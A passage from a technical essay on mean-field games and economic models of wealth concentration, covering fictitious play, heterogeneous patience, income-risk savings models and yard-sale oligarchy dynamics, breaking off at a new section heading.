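Fictitious play, an older method from 1951, does not require a careful choice of two learning rates. In every round, agents find the best response to the average of all past behaviour instead of to the latest round. In the pool game, where the plain loop never settles, the running average moves from x = 0.2 to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.3, which is the equilibrium. It reaches the equilibrium exactly only because of this starting point, but it also approaches it from other starting points because each new round counts for less in the average.

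The best response in each round is still all or nothing. Only the average policy, under which an agent draws 30% of the time, is an equilibrium. The average policy is hard to store in large problems, because averaging the parameters of several neural networks does not average their behaviour. In *Solving Continuous Mean Field Games*, Magnino, Shao and colleagues (2025) use deep reinforcement learning to find each best response, then train another network to imitate the average of the past policies. A third network learns the population distribution. Their method extends fictitious play to games with continuous states and actions in which the population changes over time.

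They define success by exploitability, the most that one agent could gain by deviating while everyone else keeps the same policy:

E(π) = max_π′ J(π′; ν^π) − J(π; ν^π),

where ν^π is the mean field that π generates. Exploitability is zero exactly at an equilibrium, so it can show how far a learned policy is from equilibrium even when no benchmark exists.

In 2018, Yaodong Yang and colleagues proposed mean-field Q-learning, which uses the mean field differently. Each agent in a finite population learns values for its own action combined with the average action of its neighbours, instead of for every combination of individual actions. Angiuli and colleagues say the purpose is to reduce the computation needed for multi-agent learning. Unlike in the two-rate method, many agents learn side by side.

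### When learning settles

Most guarantees for these methods depend on how agents respond to crowds. The plain loop is certain to converge if it is a contraction, meaning that each pass brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Many games do not meet this requirement. Fictitious play converges under a weaker one, the Lasry–Lions monotonicity condition. For a one-period game in which action a earns r(a, μ) when the population's actions have distribution μ, the condition is

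Σₐ [r(a, μ) − r(a, μ′)] · [μ(a) − μ′(a)] ≤ 0

for any two distributions μ and μ′. In plain terms, actions that become more popular must, on the whole, become less rewarding. In the pool game the sum is −λ(x − x′)², so the condition holds. In the softmax model it is J(m − m′)², so the condition holds under crowding and fails when acquiring becomes more attractive as others do it.

If the sum is strictly negative whenever μ and μ′ differ, there can be only one equilibrium. Suppose μ and μ′ were two different equilibria. The actions in μ are the best ones against μ, so switching to μ′ could not earn more, and the same holds with μ and μ′ swapped. Adding these two inequalities makes the sum at least zero, which contradicts the assumption.

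A fixed preference for acquiring adds the same amount to r(a, μ) and r(a, μ′), so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. It can move the equilibrium of a monotone game but cannot create a second one. A preference that grows as others acquire does not cancel and may violate the monotonicity condition.

*A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (2025) extends the guarantees to one-period games in which each agent learns independently, which is closer to a real population than a single learner with a simulated crowd. The proof shows why monotonicity helps. Apart from error terms, an update with learning rate η multiplies an agent's squared distance from equilibrium by 1 − 2(λ + τ)η, where λ here measures how strongly monotone the game is and τ is a small penalty added to stabilise learning. If λ is zero, only the penalty moves the agents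 towards equilibrium.

*Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games* (2026) gives algorithms for games with several periods, with explicit convergence guarantees when the condition holds only weakly. The algorithms compute an equilibrium, but the guarantees do not establish that agents would reach it on their own. *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics* (2026) uses a generalisation of the condition to several interacting populations that adjust gradually and with noise, but its result covers only populations that start near equilibrium.

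Without monoticity there may be several equilibria, such as the upper and lower states of the softmax model, and learning may not settle. If it does settle, the outcome can depend on the starting point. *A new probabilistic approach for mean field games of optimal stopping* (2026) studies games in which agents decide when to quit, and describes a learning scheme whose estimates rise each round until they reach the smallest equilibrium. This does not show that a real population would reach the same equilibrium.

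Crowding does not always bring stability either. Huang lets agents live forever and invest the fraction of wealth that would be optimal in a steady state, but starts the population away from that state. With the return function above, average investment p then follows

pₜ₊₁ = C pₜ / (1 + (C − 1)pₜ³).

The steady state is p = 1 for every C above 1. At C = 1.2 the population approaches it smoothly from below, and at C = 2 it overshoots by a smaller amount each time. At C = 4 it ends up alternating between about 0.56 and 1.47. Huang finds chaos when returns drop even more sharply. The value C = 3 in the reinforcement-learning test lies exactly on the border between settling and cycling, but a game of three periods is too short for this to show.

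### A small taste for holding wealth

Neither Huang nor Angiuli and colleagues give agents a taste for wealth itself. The calculation that follows is an original illustration based on Huang's infinite-horizon model, not a published result. In each period, let the agent receive the usual utility from consumption plus a fraction b of the utility it would get from consuming all its wealth. With b = 0.05, ρ = 0.95, γ = 0.2 and the same shocks as before, the bias works through the population in four steps:

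- An unbiased agent in the steady state invests 94.8% of its wealth at an average return of 1.0549, so its expected wealth stays constant. At the same return, a biased agent invests 95.3%.
- If everyone is biased and returns do not change, average wealth grows by 0.54% per period. After 100 periods it would be about 70% higher, and it would keep growing.
- But returns fall as total investment rises. Growth stops when the share invested multiplied by the average return is 1 again. This happens at a share of 95.2% and a return of 1.0503.
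- Total investment therefore rises only until it has pushed the return down by 0.44%. If a 1% rise in investment lowers the return by e%, investment has to rise by roughly 0.44/e percent.

The value of e is 0.5 for C = 1.2 and 1.5 for C = 2, and both populations are stable.

| | No bias | b = 0.05, C = 1.2 | b = 0.05, C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wealth invested | 94.8% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Average investment | 1.000 | 1.009 | 1.003 |
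| Average wealth | 1.055 | 1.059 | 1.053 |
| Average consumption | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.050 |

With falling returns, investment rises by less than 1% instead of growing without limit. At C = 2 the agents end up with slightly less wealth than before, because the loss in returns outweighs the extra investment. They also consume about 8% less. The damping depends on e, much as the effect of a bias in the pool game depends on λ. If e were only 0.01, investment would rise by about 55%.

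Competition reduces consumption far more here than the bias does. At C = 2, a population that held its average investment at 0.56 could consume about 0.445 per period indefinitely, eight times as much as the unbiased competitors consume.

The shared bias has no effect on concentration. All agents invest the same fraction of their wealth, so this fraction cancels out of the ratio between any two agents' holdings, which then depends only on their past shocks. In a population that starts out equal, random shocks alone raise the Gini coefficient to about 0.29 after ten periods and 0.76 after a hundred, with or without the bias. Lucky agents do not tend to drift back toward the rest, because an agent's returns do not fall as its own wealth grows.

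The damping also requires every agent to have the bias. A single biased agent among unbiased ones still invests 95.3% of its wealth, but it is too small to lower the return. Its expected wealth grows by 0.54% per period while everyone else's stays constant, so after 100 periods it is about 1.7 times that of an unbiased agent that started with the same wealth.

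## Savers who differ slightly in patience

The lone biased agent in Huang's game pulls ahead of the others by 0.54% per period, and a lead of this kind compounds. If one group's resources grow faster than everyone else's by e a year, the logarithm of the ratio between the two rises by e each year. A group that starts with a share s₀ of all resources then has, after t years, a share of

s(t) = s₀ exp(et) / (1 − s₀ + s₀ exp(et)).

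A group that starts with 1% reaches half when exp(et) equals 99, which takes about 919 years at e = 0.5% and 92 years at e = 5%. At 0.5%, the group's share is still only 1.6% after a century and takes 480 years to reach 10%.

A small difference in patience can produce the lead that this arithmetic assumes. An agent with discount rate ρ gives a benefit t years away the weight exp(−ρt), so a lower rate means more patience. (In Huang's game, ρ stood for the discount factor. A factor of 0.96 a year corresponds to a rate of about 4.1%.) If an agent's utility is the logarithm of its consumption and it earns interest at rate r, it does best when its consumption grows at the rate r − ρ. The consumption of a saver with a discount rate of 4% therefore grows 0.5 percentage points a year faster than that of a saver with a rate of 4.5%, whatever interest rate they both earn. Their total wealth grows at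 the same rates as their consumption if it includes the present value of future wages.

### Why the most patient end up with all the capital

The economist Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that such a society would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved this for a steady state, where nothing changes over time. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, studied the model in continuous time, as Ramsey had.

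The economy has a finite number of households that live forever and face no risk. Each supplies the same amount of labour for a wage and can own capital, which it rents to firms. Households cannot borrow. Each additional unit of capital adds less to output than the one before, so the interest rate r, net of depreciation, falls as total capital rises.

A household that owns capital adds to it when r is above its own discount rate and runs it down when r is below. Suppose that r is 5% and that two households have discount rates of 4% and 4.5%. Both save, so capital accumulates and r falls. At 4.5% the less patient household stops saving, but the other continues and pushes r lower still. The less patient household now prefers to consume its capital. The more patient one stops saving only when r reaches 4%, and at that rate the other keeps running down its capital until none is left. Since it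 cannot borrow, it then lives on its wage. (Households in the model foresee the whole path of r, which changes the route but not where it ends.)

In the steady state, total capital K* satisfies

f′(K*) = ρ₁ + δ,

where f′ is the output from one more unit of capital, δ is the rate of depreciation and ρ₁ is the discount rate of the most patient household. The other households' discount rates do not appear, so the size of the lead makes no difference to the outcome. If all households are exactly equally patient, any division of K* among them can last. With the slightest difference, only one division can. The critical value of the lead is zero.

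The difference in patience determines how long the less patient households take to run out of capital. Consider a household with logarithmic utility that owns capital worth five years of its wages, in an economy where more patient households already hold r at 4%. If its discount rate is 5%, it runs out of capital after about 37 years. At 4.5% it takes 58 years, and at 4.1% it takes 207. Its capital reaches zero in finite time because its consumption falls steadily towards a constant wage. The transition lasts much longer if the patient group starts out small, because r stays near the majority's discount rate until the patient group has accumulated enough capital to push r down.

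Becker's theorem covers only the steady state, not whether an economy reaches it. Mitra and Sorger prove that in continuous time it always does, and that from some finite date onwards the most patient household owns all the capital. In discrete time, researchers have shown only that, under standard assumptions, every household except the most patient one runs out of capital again and again. These households may rebuild their holdings in between, and total capital can cycle or behave chaotically, as it does in Huang's game when returns fall sharply. In one example from 2012, even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital.

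Even when the patient household owns all the capital, the less patient households keep their wages, which rise if the patient household's saving leaves the economy with more capital. The example below shows how much depends on who has the bias. Output per household is k^(1/3), where k is capital per household, and 5% of capital wears out each year. In the first column, everyone has a discount rate of 4% and the same amount of capital. In the second, everyone's rate is 3.5%. In the third, only one household in a thousand has the lower rate.

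| | All at 4% | All at 3.5% | One in a thousand at 3.5%, the rest at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital per household | 7.13 | 7.77 | 7.77 |
| Wage | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Consumption of a typical household | 1.57 | 1.59 | 1.32 |
| Gini coefficient of capital | 0 | 0 | 0.999 |

Total capital rises by 9% whether all households have the bias or only one does. If all have it, they stay equal and consume slightly more in the long run. If only one has it, the others consume more while they run down their capital, but end up consuming 16% less than at the start.

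The third column also strains the assumptions of a mean-field model. Every household takes the interest rate as given, including the one that owns all the capital and could raise the rate by saving less.

### Savers who face income risk

Households in Becker's model know their future wages exactly, but real households save partly because they might lose their income. This risk gives even impatient households a reason to hold some wealth. The standard model of such saving is the Aiyagari–Bewley–Huggett economy, in which all households have the same preferences and differ only in how lucky they have been with their incomes. *Income and Wealth Distribution in Macroeconomics* (Achdou, Han, Lasry, Lions and Moll, 2022) recasts it as a mean-field game.

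The model consists of two equations linked by the interest rate. Achdou and Tang (2027), in *Continuous-Time Heterogeneous Agent Models with Recursive Utility and Preference for Late Resolution*, write them out for two income levels, a low one (y₁) and a high one (y₂). With ordinary utility, the saver's choice solves

ρvⱼ(a) = max_c { u(c) + vⱼ′(a)(yⱼ + ra − c) } + λⱼ(vₖ(a) − vⱼ(a)),

where j is the household's current income level and k is the other one. The terms have the following meanings:

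- vⱼ(a) is the total discounted utility that a household with wealth a and income yⱼ can expect from now on. Multiplying it by the discount rate ρ turns this total into a flow per unit of time, which the right-hand side breaks down.
- u(c) is the utility of consuming at rate c now.
- yⱼ + ra − c is saving, which is income plus interest minus consumption. The household values each unit saved at vⱼ′(a), the gain from having slightly more wealth. At the best choice, one more unit of consumption is worth exactly as much as one more unit of wealth.
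- λⱼ is the rate at which income switches to the other level. The switch changes the household's prospects by vₖ(a) − vⱼ(a), a loss if the income drops and a gain if it rises.

Wealth must also stay at or above a borrowing limit, so a household at the limit cannot consume more than its income after interest.

The second equation describes the distribution of households. If sⱼ(a) is the saving that the first equation prescribes, and gⱼ(a) is the density of households with income yⱼ and wealth a, a stationary distribution satisfies

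0 = −d/da [sⱼ(a) gⱼ(a)] − λⱼgⱼ(a) + λₖgₖ(a).

The first term is the net inflow of households that reach wealth a by saving or spending. The second counts those that leave the group because their income changes, and the third counts those that join it for the same reason. The three terms must add up to zero for the distribution to stay constant. A separate balance applies at the borrowing limit, where a positive fraction of households can have exactly the same wealth.

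In Huggett's version, households trade a fixed supply B of bonds, and the interest rate r has to make their total wealth equal B. In Aiyagari's version, their wealth is the capital that firms use, so r + δ has to equal the output from one more unit of capital. A modeller solves either version with the two-step loop: guess r, solve the first equation, use the result in the second, add up the households' wealth, and adjust r until the market balances. Households don't need to know the distribution, because it affects them only through the interest rate.

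The equilibrium interest rate is always below the shared discount rate, ρ. Höfer (2025), in *Stationary Heterogeneous-Agent Models in Continuous Time*, proves that total savings grow without limit as the interest rate r approaches ρ. Households save as a precaution, so if interest fully compensated them for waiting, they would never stop saving. At a lower r, impatience eventually outweighs the wish for more security. Achdou and Tang (2026), in *Finite difference methods for a continuous-time heterogeneous agent model with recursive utility*, state that for one class of preferences, even high-income households run down their savings above a certain level of wealth, so no fortune can grow forever. Huang's game had no such force pulling lucky agents back towards the rest.

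If all savers share a bias that lowers ρ, households want to hold more wealth at any given interest rate. In Aiyagari's version, total capital rises and r falls until desired wealth and capital are in balance again. In Huggett's version, the supply of bonds is fixed, so r falls and total wealth stays at B.

When some savers are more patient than others, each group needs its own pair of equations, but all groups face the same interest rate r. Suppose r is 3.9% and the groups' discount rates are 4% and 4.5%. The first group's discount rate exceeds r by 0.1 percentage points and the second's by 0.6, so the net disadvantage of postponing consumption is six times as large for the second group. Because desired savings grow without limit as r approaches a saver's discount rate, this small difference in patience can produce a large difference in wealth. The less patient group need not end up with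 nothing, because it still wants a reserve against bad times.

How much protection this gives them depends on the risk. Höfer derives the exact condition under which households hold nothing above the borrowing limit in the long run. For logarithmic utility, two income levels and no borrowing, it simplifies to

ρ − r ≥ λ(y₂/y₁ − 1),

where λ is the rate at which the high income drops to the low one. If income falls by 10% once every ten years on average, the right-hand side is 1.1 percentage points. A group that is less patient than the leaders by at least this much ends up without savings, just as in Becker's model. If income halves instead, the threshold is 10 points, and almost any group would keep a reserve.

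### Krusell and Smith's experiment

In *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy* (1998), Per Krusell and Anthony Smith measured the effect of a small spread in patience. Households in their model move in and out of work, and the whole economy alternates between good and bad times, a form of common noise. Carmona shows that the model fits the mean-field game framework and that Krusell and Smith's algorithm, published years before the theory existed, follows the same loop. The algorithm tracks average capital instead of the full distribution of wealth, which they found accurate enough.

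In their benchmark, every household has a quarterly discount factor of 0.99. In a second version, the factor is 0.9858, 0.9894 or 0.9930, equivalent to annual discount rates of about 5.7%, 4.3% and 2.8%. At any time, 80% of households have the middle value and 10% have each of the others. A household's patience changes at random, but it stays at either extreme for an average of 50 years, roughly a generation.

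| | Same patience | Three levels of patience | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of wealth | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Share of the richest 1% | 3% | 24% | 30% |
| Share of the richest 5% | 11% | 55% | 51% |
| Share of the richest 10% | 19% | 73% | 64% |
| Share of the richest 20% | 35% | 88% | 79% |

Unemployment risk alone produces far less inequality than exists in the United States. Adding a difference of 0.0036 between neighbouring discount factors more than triples the Gini coefficient and multiplies the top 1%'s share by eight. Over a single 50-year spell, a household at 0.9930 doubles its consumption relative to one at 0.9894, provided utility is logarithmic and neither household is at its borrowing limit.

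The close match with the American figures is weak evidence that differences in patience cause American inequality, because Krusell and Smith chose the spread with those figures in mind. The second version also lets some households go into debt, so patience is not the only change. Still, the experiment shows that small, temporary differences in patience can concentrate wealth heavily. The top 1% still hold much less than all the wealth, and the interest rate does not have to fall to the most patient households' discount rate.

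### When wealth itself gives utility

Patient agents accumulate wealth because they care about future consumption. An agent with an acquisitive bias in the ordinary sense would also value the wealth itself. Economists have used such preferences since the 1960s to represent a concern for status or "the spirit of capitalism", and have found that Becker's result does not hold under them.

Suppose a household's utility at each moment is ln c + b ln a, where b measures its taste for wealth. A unit of wealth now pays in two ways, through interest and through the pleasure of owning it. The household stops accumulating when the two together equal its discount rate:

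ρ = r + bc/a.

In a steady state it consumes its wage w plus its interest ra. Substituting this for c gives

a = bw / (ρ − (1 + b)r).

Every household with a positive b now holds some wealth, however impatient it is. As its wealth shrinks, the household values each remaining unit more, until it no longer wants to spend down its wealth.

The table applies this formula to the example economy, where output per household is k^(1/3). Half the households have a discount rate of 4% and the other half have a rate of 4.5%. The figures are a worked illustration, not results from a published model.

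| Taste for wealth b, shared by all | Share of capital held by the more patient half | Capital per household |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 7.13 |
| 0.001 | 98% | 7.14 |
| 0.01 | 85% | 7.30 |
| 0.05 | 64% | 8.20 |

A stronger shared taste for wealth raises total capital and spreads it more evenly between the two groups. Patience and the taste for wealth both encourage saving, but the shared taste limits the concentration that unequal patience causes. This depends on the taste being logarithmic, which makes the first units of wealth far more valuable than later ones. If additional wealth did not become less valuable as wealth grew, the poor would have no special reason to hold on to theirs.

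The outcome reverses if only some households have the taste. If everyone is equally patient but one group has a b of 0.01 and the rest have a b of zero, the first group keeps accumulating capital after r has fallen below the common discount rate. The others then have no reason to hold capital and run theirs down to zero. The first group ends up with all the capital even if its b is tiny, just as a slightly more patient group would.

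### Finite lives, taxes and changing preferences

Becker's result holds only if the wealth of patient agents keeps growing faster for long enough, and critics can point to several things that interrupt this growth, most obviously death. Suppose that 2% of agents die each year, that newcomers with a standard amount of wealth replace them, and that the wealth of patient agents grows by 0.5% a year while that of the others stays constant. In the long run, the average patient agent has only 0.02/(0.02 − 0.005) = 1.33 times as much wealth as the others. If 1% of agents are patient, their share of total wealth settles at about 1.3%, whereas without deaths it would reach half after 919 years. Wealth also varies among patient agents because the older ones are richer, but their Gini coefficient is only 0.14.

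The critical value of the lead is now the replacement rate of 2% a year. If the lead is larger than this, the average wealth of the patient group grows without limit, because the survivors accumulate wealth faster than deaths remove it. This holds only while returns stay constant, and in a full model r would fall. Inheritance weakens the objection. If children inherit both their parents' wealth and their patience, the family behaves like one agent that never dies, and Becker's logic applies to it.

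Newcomers can change the outcome even if nobody dies. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, study a growing population in which new agents live forever but start with no wealth. They prove that, under certain conditions on technology and utility, the economy has a unique stationary equilibrium in per-capita terms. This equilibrium can take one of two forms, only one of which is the outcome Ramsey predicted.

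A flat tax on interest income reduces total capital without changing who owns it, unless the government hands out some of the revenue as capital. If the tax takes a fraction τ of everyone's interest, each saver earns an after-tax return of (1 − τ)r. The most patient households still save until this return equals their discount rate, and at that point everyone else still prefers to run down their capital.

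Under a progressive tax, a small lead in patience once again has a limited effect. Suppose the interest rate before tax settles at 5% and the marginal tax rate on interest rises by one percentage point for every unit of capital a household owns. A household with a discount rate of 4% stops saving at 20 units, where the tax takes 20% of any additional interest and leaves a return of 4%. A household with a discount rate of 4.1% stops at 18 units. The more patient household ends up 11% richer instead of owning everything. The critical lead in this example is one percentage point, because a household with a discount rate of 5% or more would hold nothing.

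If patience switches at random, as in Krusell and Smith's model, no household stays the most patient forever. A household whose wealth grows 0.5% a year faster for 50 years ends up about 28% richer than it would otherwise have been. When it becomes less patient, it wants to hold less wealth and starts spending the excess. Slower switching gives fortunes longer to build up, and with no switching the most patient household keeps its lead permanently.

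Patience may instead respond to wealth. Suppose an agent's discount rate rises by 0.1 percentage points for every rise in its consumption equal to 10% of some baseline. An agent whose discount rate starts 0.5 points below the others' loses that advantage once its consumption exceeds theirs by 50% of the baseline, and the gap between them stops growing. But if agents become more patient as they get richer, whoever is ahead saves more, and a lead that began by chance can sustain itself.

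## Random trade with a small advantage for the richer party

A lead that begins by chance can also sustain itself among agents that neither save nor choose anything. The simplest example is the yard-sale model, which Anirban Chakraborti proposed in 2002 and Brian Hayes named soon afterwards. Two agents meet at random and toss a fair coin, and the loser pays the winner a fixed fraction of the poorer agent's wealth. *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2015) interprets the payment as a pricing mistake. When two agents trade goods, wealth moves between them only if one overpays. The stake depends on the poorer agent's wealth because people rarely risk a large part of what they own in one transaction.

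### Why a fair coin favours whoever is ahead

Suppose A and B start with 100 units each, the stake is 20% of the poorer agent's wealth, and they take turns winning.

| Toss | Stake | Winner | A's wealth | B's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | A | 120 | 80 |
| 2 | 16 | B | 104 | 96 |
| 3 | 19.2 | A | 123.2 | 76.8 |
| 4 | 15.4 | B | 107.8 | 92.2 |

Each agent has won twice, but B has lost almost 8 units. The agents differ only in that A won the first toss. While B is poorer, a win multiplies its wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8, so one of each leaves it with 96% of what it had, and ten of each leave it with 66%.

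The further B falls behind, the harder it is for B to recover. If B has 20 units and A has 180, losing a trade costs B 20% of its wealth but A only about 2%. B would need nine wins in a row to overtake A.

The game is still fair in the sense that each toss leaves B's expected wealth unchanged, because rare winning streaks make up for the usual slow decline. The process settles only when one agent has practically everything, so an agent that holds 20 of the 200 units has a 10% chance of being that agent. Likewise, in a larger population, a group that starts with 10% of all wealth has a 10% chance of containing the eventual owner of everything. The group's expected share stays at 10% even as concentration rises to its maximum.

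In earlier work, Boghosian and two co-authors proved that in very large populations with small stakes, the Gini coefficient of wealth never falls and approaches 1. This happens even though no agent in the model is biased or skilled.

### Redistribution and a tilted coin

*Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* adds two opposing forces to the model. Every agent pays a fraction τ of its wealth per unit of time into a pool, which is divided equally among all agents. The coin is also biased towards the richer party, and the bias grows with the gap in wealth. Boghosian and colleagues call this wealth-attained advantage and measure it with a parameter ζ. *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (Polk and Boghosian, 2020) gives mortgages as an example, since rich borrowers pay lower interest rates than poor ones.

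Let average wealth be 1. When an agent with wealth w meets one with wealth x during a short time step Δt, its wealth changes by

Δw = τ(1 − w)Δt + s √Δt min(w, x),

where s is +1 if the agent wins and −1 if it loses. The stake is a fraction √Δt of the poorer agent's wealth, and the average of s is

E[s] = ζ √Δt (w − x).

For example, let the stake be 10%, so that Δt is 0.01, and let τ and ζ both be 0.1. With each trade, an agent pays 0.1% of its wealth into the pool. An agent that is richer than the other by the average wealth wins 50.5% of the time.

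An equation for the whole distribution requires two averages over the possible opponents x. The average change in wealth per unit of time is

M(w) = τ(1 − w) + ζ E[(w − x) min(w, x)],

and the average squared change is

D(w) = E[min(w, x)²].

As the steps become very small, higher powers of the change stop mattering. The density P(w) of agents with wealth w then follows a Fokker–Planck equation, the standard equation for a quantity that moves in many small random steps:

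∂P/∂t = −∂/∂w [M(w) P] + ½ ∂²/∂w² [D(w) P].

The first term on the right shifts agents at their average speed, and the second spreads them out. Both M and D depend on P, because P determines which opponents an agent is likely to meet. The equation corresponds to the second step of the mean-field loop. There is no first step because these agents make no decisions.

### The threshold and the condensed share

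The threshold is easiest to find by following one agent that is far richer than everyone else and holds a share c of all wealth. When w is much larger than x, the product (w − x) min(w, x) is close to wx, and x averages 1 − c because the other agents hold only that much per head. Trade therefore brings the rich agent ζ(1 − c)w per unit of time, and redistribution takes τw. The payment it gets back from the pool is negligible, and so is the luck of individual tosses, because each stake is tiny compared with its fortune. Its share then changes at the rate

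dc/dt = c[ζ(1 − c) − τ].

Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, derive this equation. If ζ is below τ, even the largest fortune shrinks back towards the rest. If ζ is above τ, it grows until the bracket is zero, which happens at

c = 1 − τ/ζ.

The critical value is therefore ζ = τ. The 2015 paper had already found the same share, to eight significant digits, by solving the equation for P numerically.

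The table applies these formulas to a population of many millions in which redistribution takes 1% of wealth a year. The last column shows how long the richest agent takes to go from 0.1% of all wealth to half of its long-run share.

| ζ relative to τ | Long-run share of the richest agent | Years to reach half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | |
| 1.1 | 9.1% | 4,500 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 1,160 |
| 2 | 50% | 620 |
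| 10 | 90% | 76 |

Just above the threshold, the condensed share is small and takes millennia to form. Whether wealth condenses depends on the ratio of ζ to τ, so even a very small advantage is enough if redistribution is even weaker. Without redistribution, wealth condenses even at ζ = 0.

Boghosian and colleagues also simulated populations of 64, 128, 256 and 512 agents. In small populations the richest agent's share rises gradually around the threshold, but as the number of agents grows, the share approaches the predicted curve, which stays at zero up to ζ = τ and then bends sharply upwards.

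If the redistribution rate varies with wealth, the threshold depends only on the rate for the very largest fortunes. Boghosian and colleagues suggest this may help explain why the very rich lobby so hard against taxes while giving little attention to individual deals.

Extending the calculation above to two very rich agents shows that only one large fortune can last. Once the larger fortune has reached its long-run share, the smaller one shrinks at the rate ζ − τ, because its owner is the poorer party when the two trade.

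The Gini coefficient is a poor guide to whether wealth has condensed. With a fair coin and τ = 0.1 there is no condensation, yet a formula that Boghosian and colleagues fitted to their numerical results gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.62. If the ordinary agents have a Gini coefficient g among themselves, the coefficient for the whole population above the threshold is

G = 1 − (τ/ζ)(1 − g).

The 2016 paper prints this formula with a sign error, but the version here follows from the paper's definitions. With g = 0.62 and ζ 10% above τ, one agent among millions holds 9% of the wealth, yet the Gini coefficient G is 0.65, only slightly above g.

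### What condensation means in the limit

The mean-field density P measures the share of agents at each wealth level, so the richest agent's contribution to it vanishes as the population grows. Above the threshold, P still accounts for all the agents but not all the wealth, and average wealth under P is τ/ζ instead of 1.

To account for the rest, Boghosian and colleagues add a separate term that contains wealth but no agents. They construct it by letting a fraction ε of agents each hold c/ε times the average wealth, then shrinking ε to zero. If c is one half, one agent in a thousand might hold 500 times the average, or one in a million might hold 500,000 times. These agents own half of the total wealth however small ε becomes. Condensation means that part of the wealth has moved from the ordinary distribution into this term.

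The upper tail of P, the wealth distribution without the oligarch, falls off as fast as that of a normal distribution both below and above the threshold. Only at the threshold itself does it fall off more slowly, like an exponential. At ζ = 2τ, P contains few large fortunes and accounts for only half of the total wealth, because the oligarch holds the rest. In a game, an agent that large could shift the mean field by itself, which the basic theory assumes no single agent can do.

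### Why the form of the bias matters

In this model, the richer party's advantage is zero between equals and grows smoothly with the wealth gap. The condensed share rises continuously from zero as ζ passes τ. The oligarch stops growing before it owns everything because the more it owns, the less the others have left for it to win, while redistribution keeps taking the same fraction of its wealth.

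In 2007, Cristian Moukarzel and colleagues studied a yard-sale model in which the bias is the same whatever the gap in wealth. In that model, the richest agent's share jumps from zero to everything at the critical value of the bias. Boghosian and colleagues later described the bias as an advantage for the richer agent, but Polk and Boghosian described it as an advantage for the poorer one. Without redistribution, only an advantage for the poorer agent could prevent condensation, since even a fair coin leads to one agent owning everything. With a stake of 20%, an agent that is far behind has to win more than 55% of its tosses for its wealth to grow in the typical case. If poorer agents win less often than that, they keep falling behind until one agent has everything, while above that rate they recover. Partial ownership is not stable because nothing else limits the richest agent's wealth.

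Suppose the richer party has a fixed advantage, so that the average of s is κ√Δt whenever an agent is the richer party, where κ is a constant. A very rich agent then gains at most κ per unit of time from trade, however rich it is, while redistribution takes τw. On average, its wealth stops growing at about 1 + κ/τ times average wealth. This is a negligible share of the total in a large population, so wealth does not condense for any positive τ. The threshold at ζ = τ therefore depends on the assumption that the advantage keeps growing with wealth.

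This assumption also means that even a small ζ gives the oligarch a large advantage. With 512 agents, a stake of 1% and ζ = 0.2, if two agents' wealth differs by the average wealth, the richer one wins 50.1% of their tosses. An agent that holds half of all wealth wins about 76% of its tosses against ordinary agents. Many real advantages probably level off sooner. A millionaire may get a lower mortgage rate than a poor borrower, but a billionaire can't get a discount a thousand times larger.

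The master's thesis *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (Wagner, 2025) reports that when richer agents gain additional advantages, the initial distribution of wealth can determine how the population develops.

### Random returns instead of coin tosses

Bouchaud and Mézard (2000), in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy*, gave the phenomenon its name. Their agents do not win wealth from each other by coin toss. Each agent's wealth grows or shrinks at its own random rate, as if it were invested in shares or housing, and agents also spend part of their wealth on what others produce. If everyone trades equally with everyone else, the wealth Wᵢ of agent i follows

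dWᵢ/dt = rᵢ(t)Wᵢ + J(W̄ − Wᵢ),

where W̄ is average wealth, J is the rate of exchange, and rᵢ(t) is a random return with variance 2σ². Exchange pulls every agent towards the average, exactly as flat redistribution does in the yard-sale model.

In the long run, the fraction of agents with more than w times the average wealth falls in proportion to w^(−μ) when w is large, with

μ = 1 + J/σ².

This is a Pareto tail, which contains far more large fortunes than a normal distribution. A lower μ means more inequality. Bouchaud and Mézard suggest that σ is about 10% per square root of a year, so σ² is 0.01. An exchange rate of 1% a year then gives μ = 2, and a rate of 0.1% gives μ = 1.1. In a population of a million, the richest agent would typically hold about 0.07% of all wealth when μ = 2 and 3% when μ = 1.1.

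These shares shrink towards zero as the population grows, so wealth does not condense. Condensation would require μ to be below 1, where the largest fortune grows as fast as the total, but the mean-field formula keeps μ above 1 for any positive J. The rich and poor also change places, over roughly 100 years when μ is 2.

The result changes if agents trade with only a few others. Bouchaud and Mézard simulated a random network in which each agent had four trading partners on average, and found that wealth condenses when J/σ² falls below about 0.3. The mean-field version doesn't show this because every agent trades with the whole population, which spreads wealth too efficiently. (*Bouchaud-Mézard model on a random network* (2012) uses the word "condensation" more loosely, to mean an infinite variance of wealth, which already occurs at μ = 2 in the mean-field version.) Condensation also appears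 in models with fixed total wealth. In *Wealth Condensation in Pareto Macro-Economies*, a single agent holds a finite fraction of the wealth once average wealth passes a critical value.

Luck in this model is temporary, whereas an acquisitive bias would persist. In *Fluctuations and multifractality in stochastic models of interface growth and population dynamics*, Bernard (2026) gives agents both random returns and lasting differences in growth rate, and examines which of the two causes wealth to concentrate. In the simplest case there is no luck, and one agent's wealth grows faster than everyone else's by e. A short calculation for a very large population shows that if e is below the exchange rate J, exchange spreads the extra growth among the others and the favoured agent's share goes to zero. If e is above J, the share approaches 1 − J/e. The condensed share in the yard-sale model has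 the same form, with ζ in place of e. At an exchange rate of 1% a year, an agent with a 0.5% lead in growth ends up with a negligible share of the wealth, while an agent with a 2% lead ends up with half.

### Agents that choose their trades

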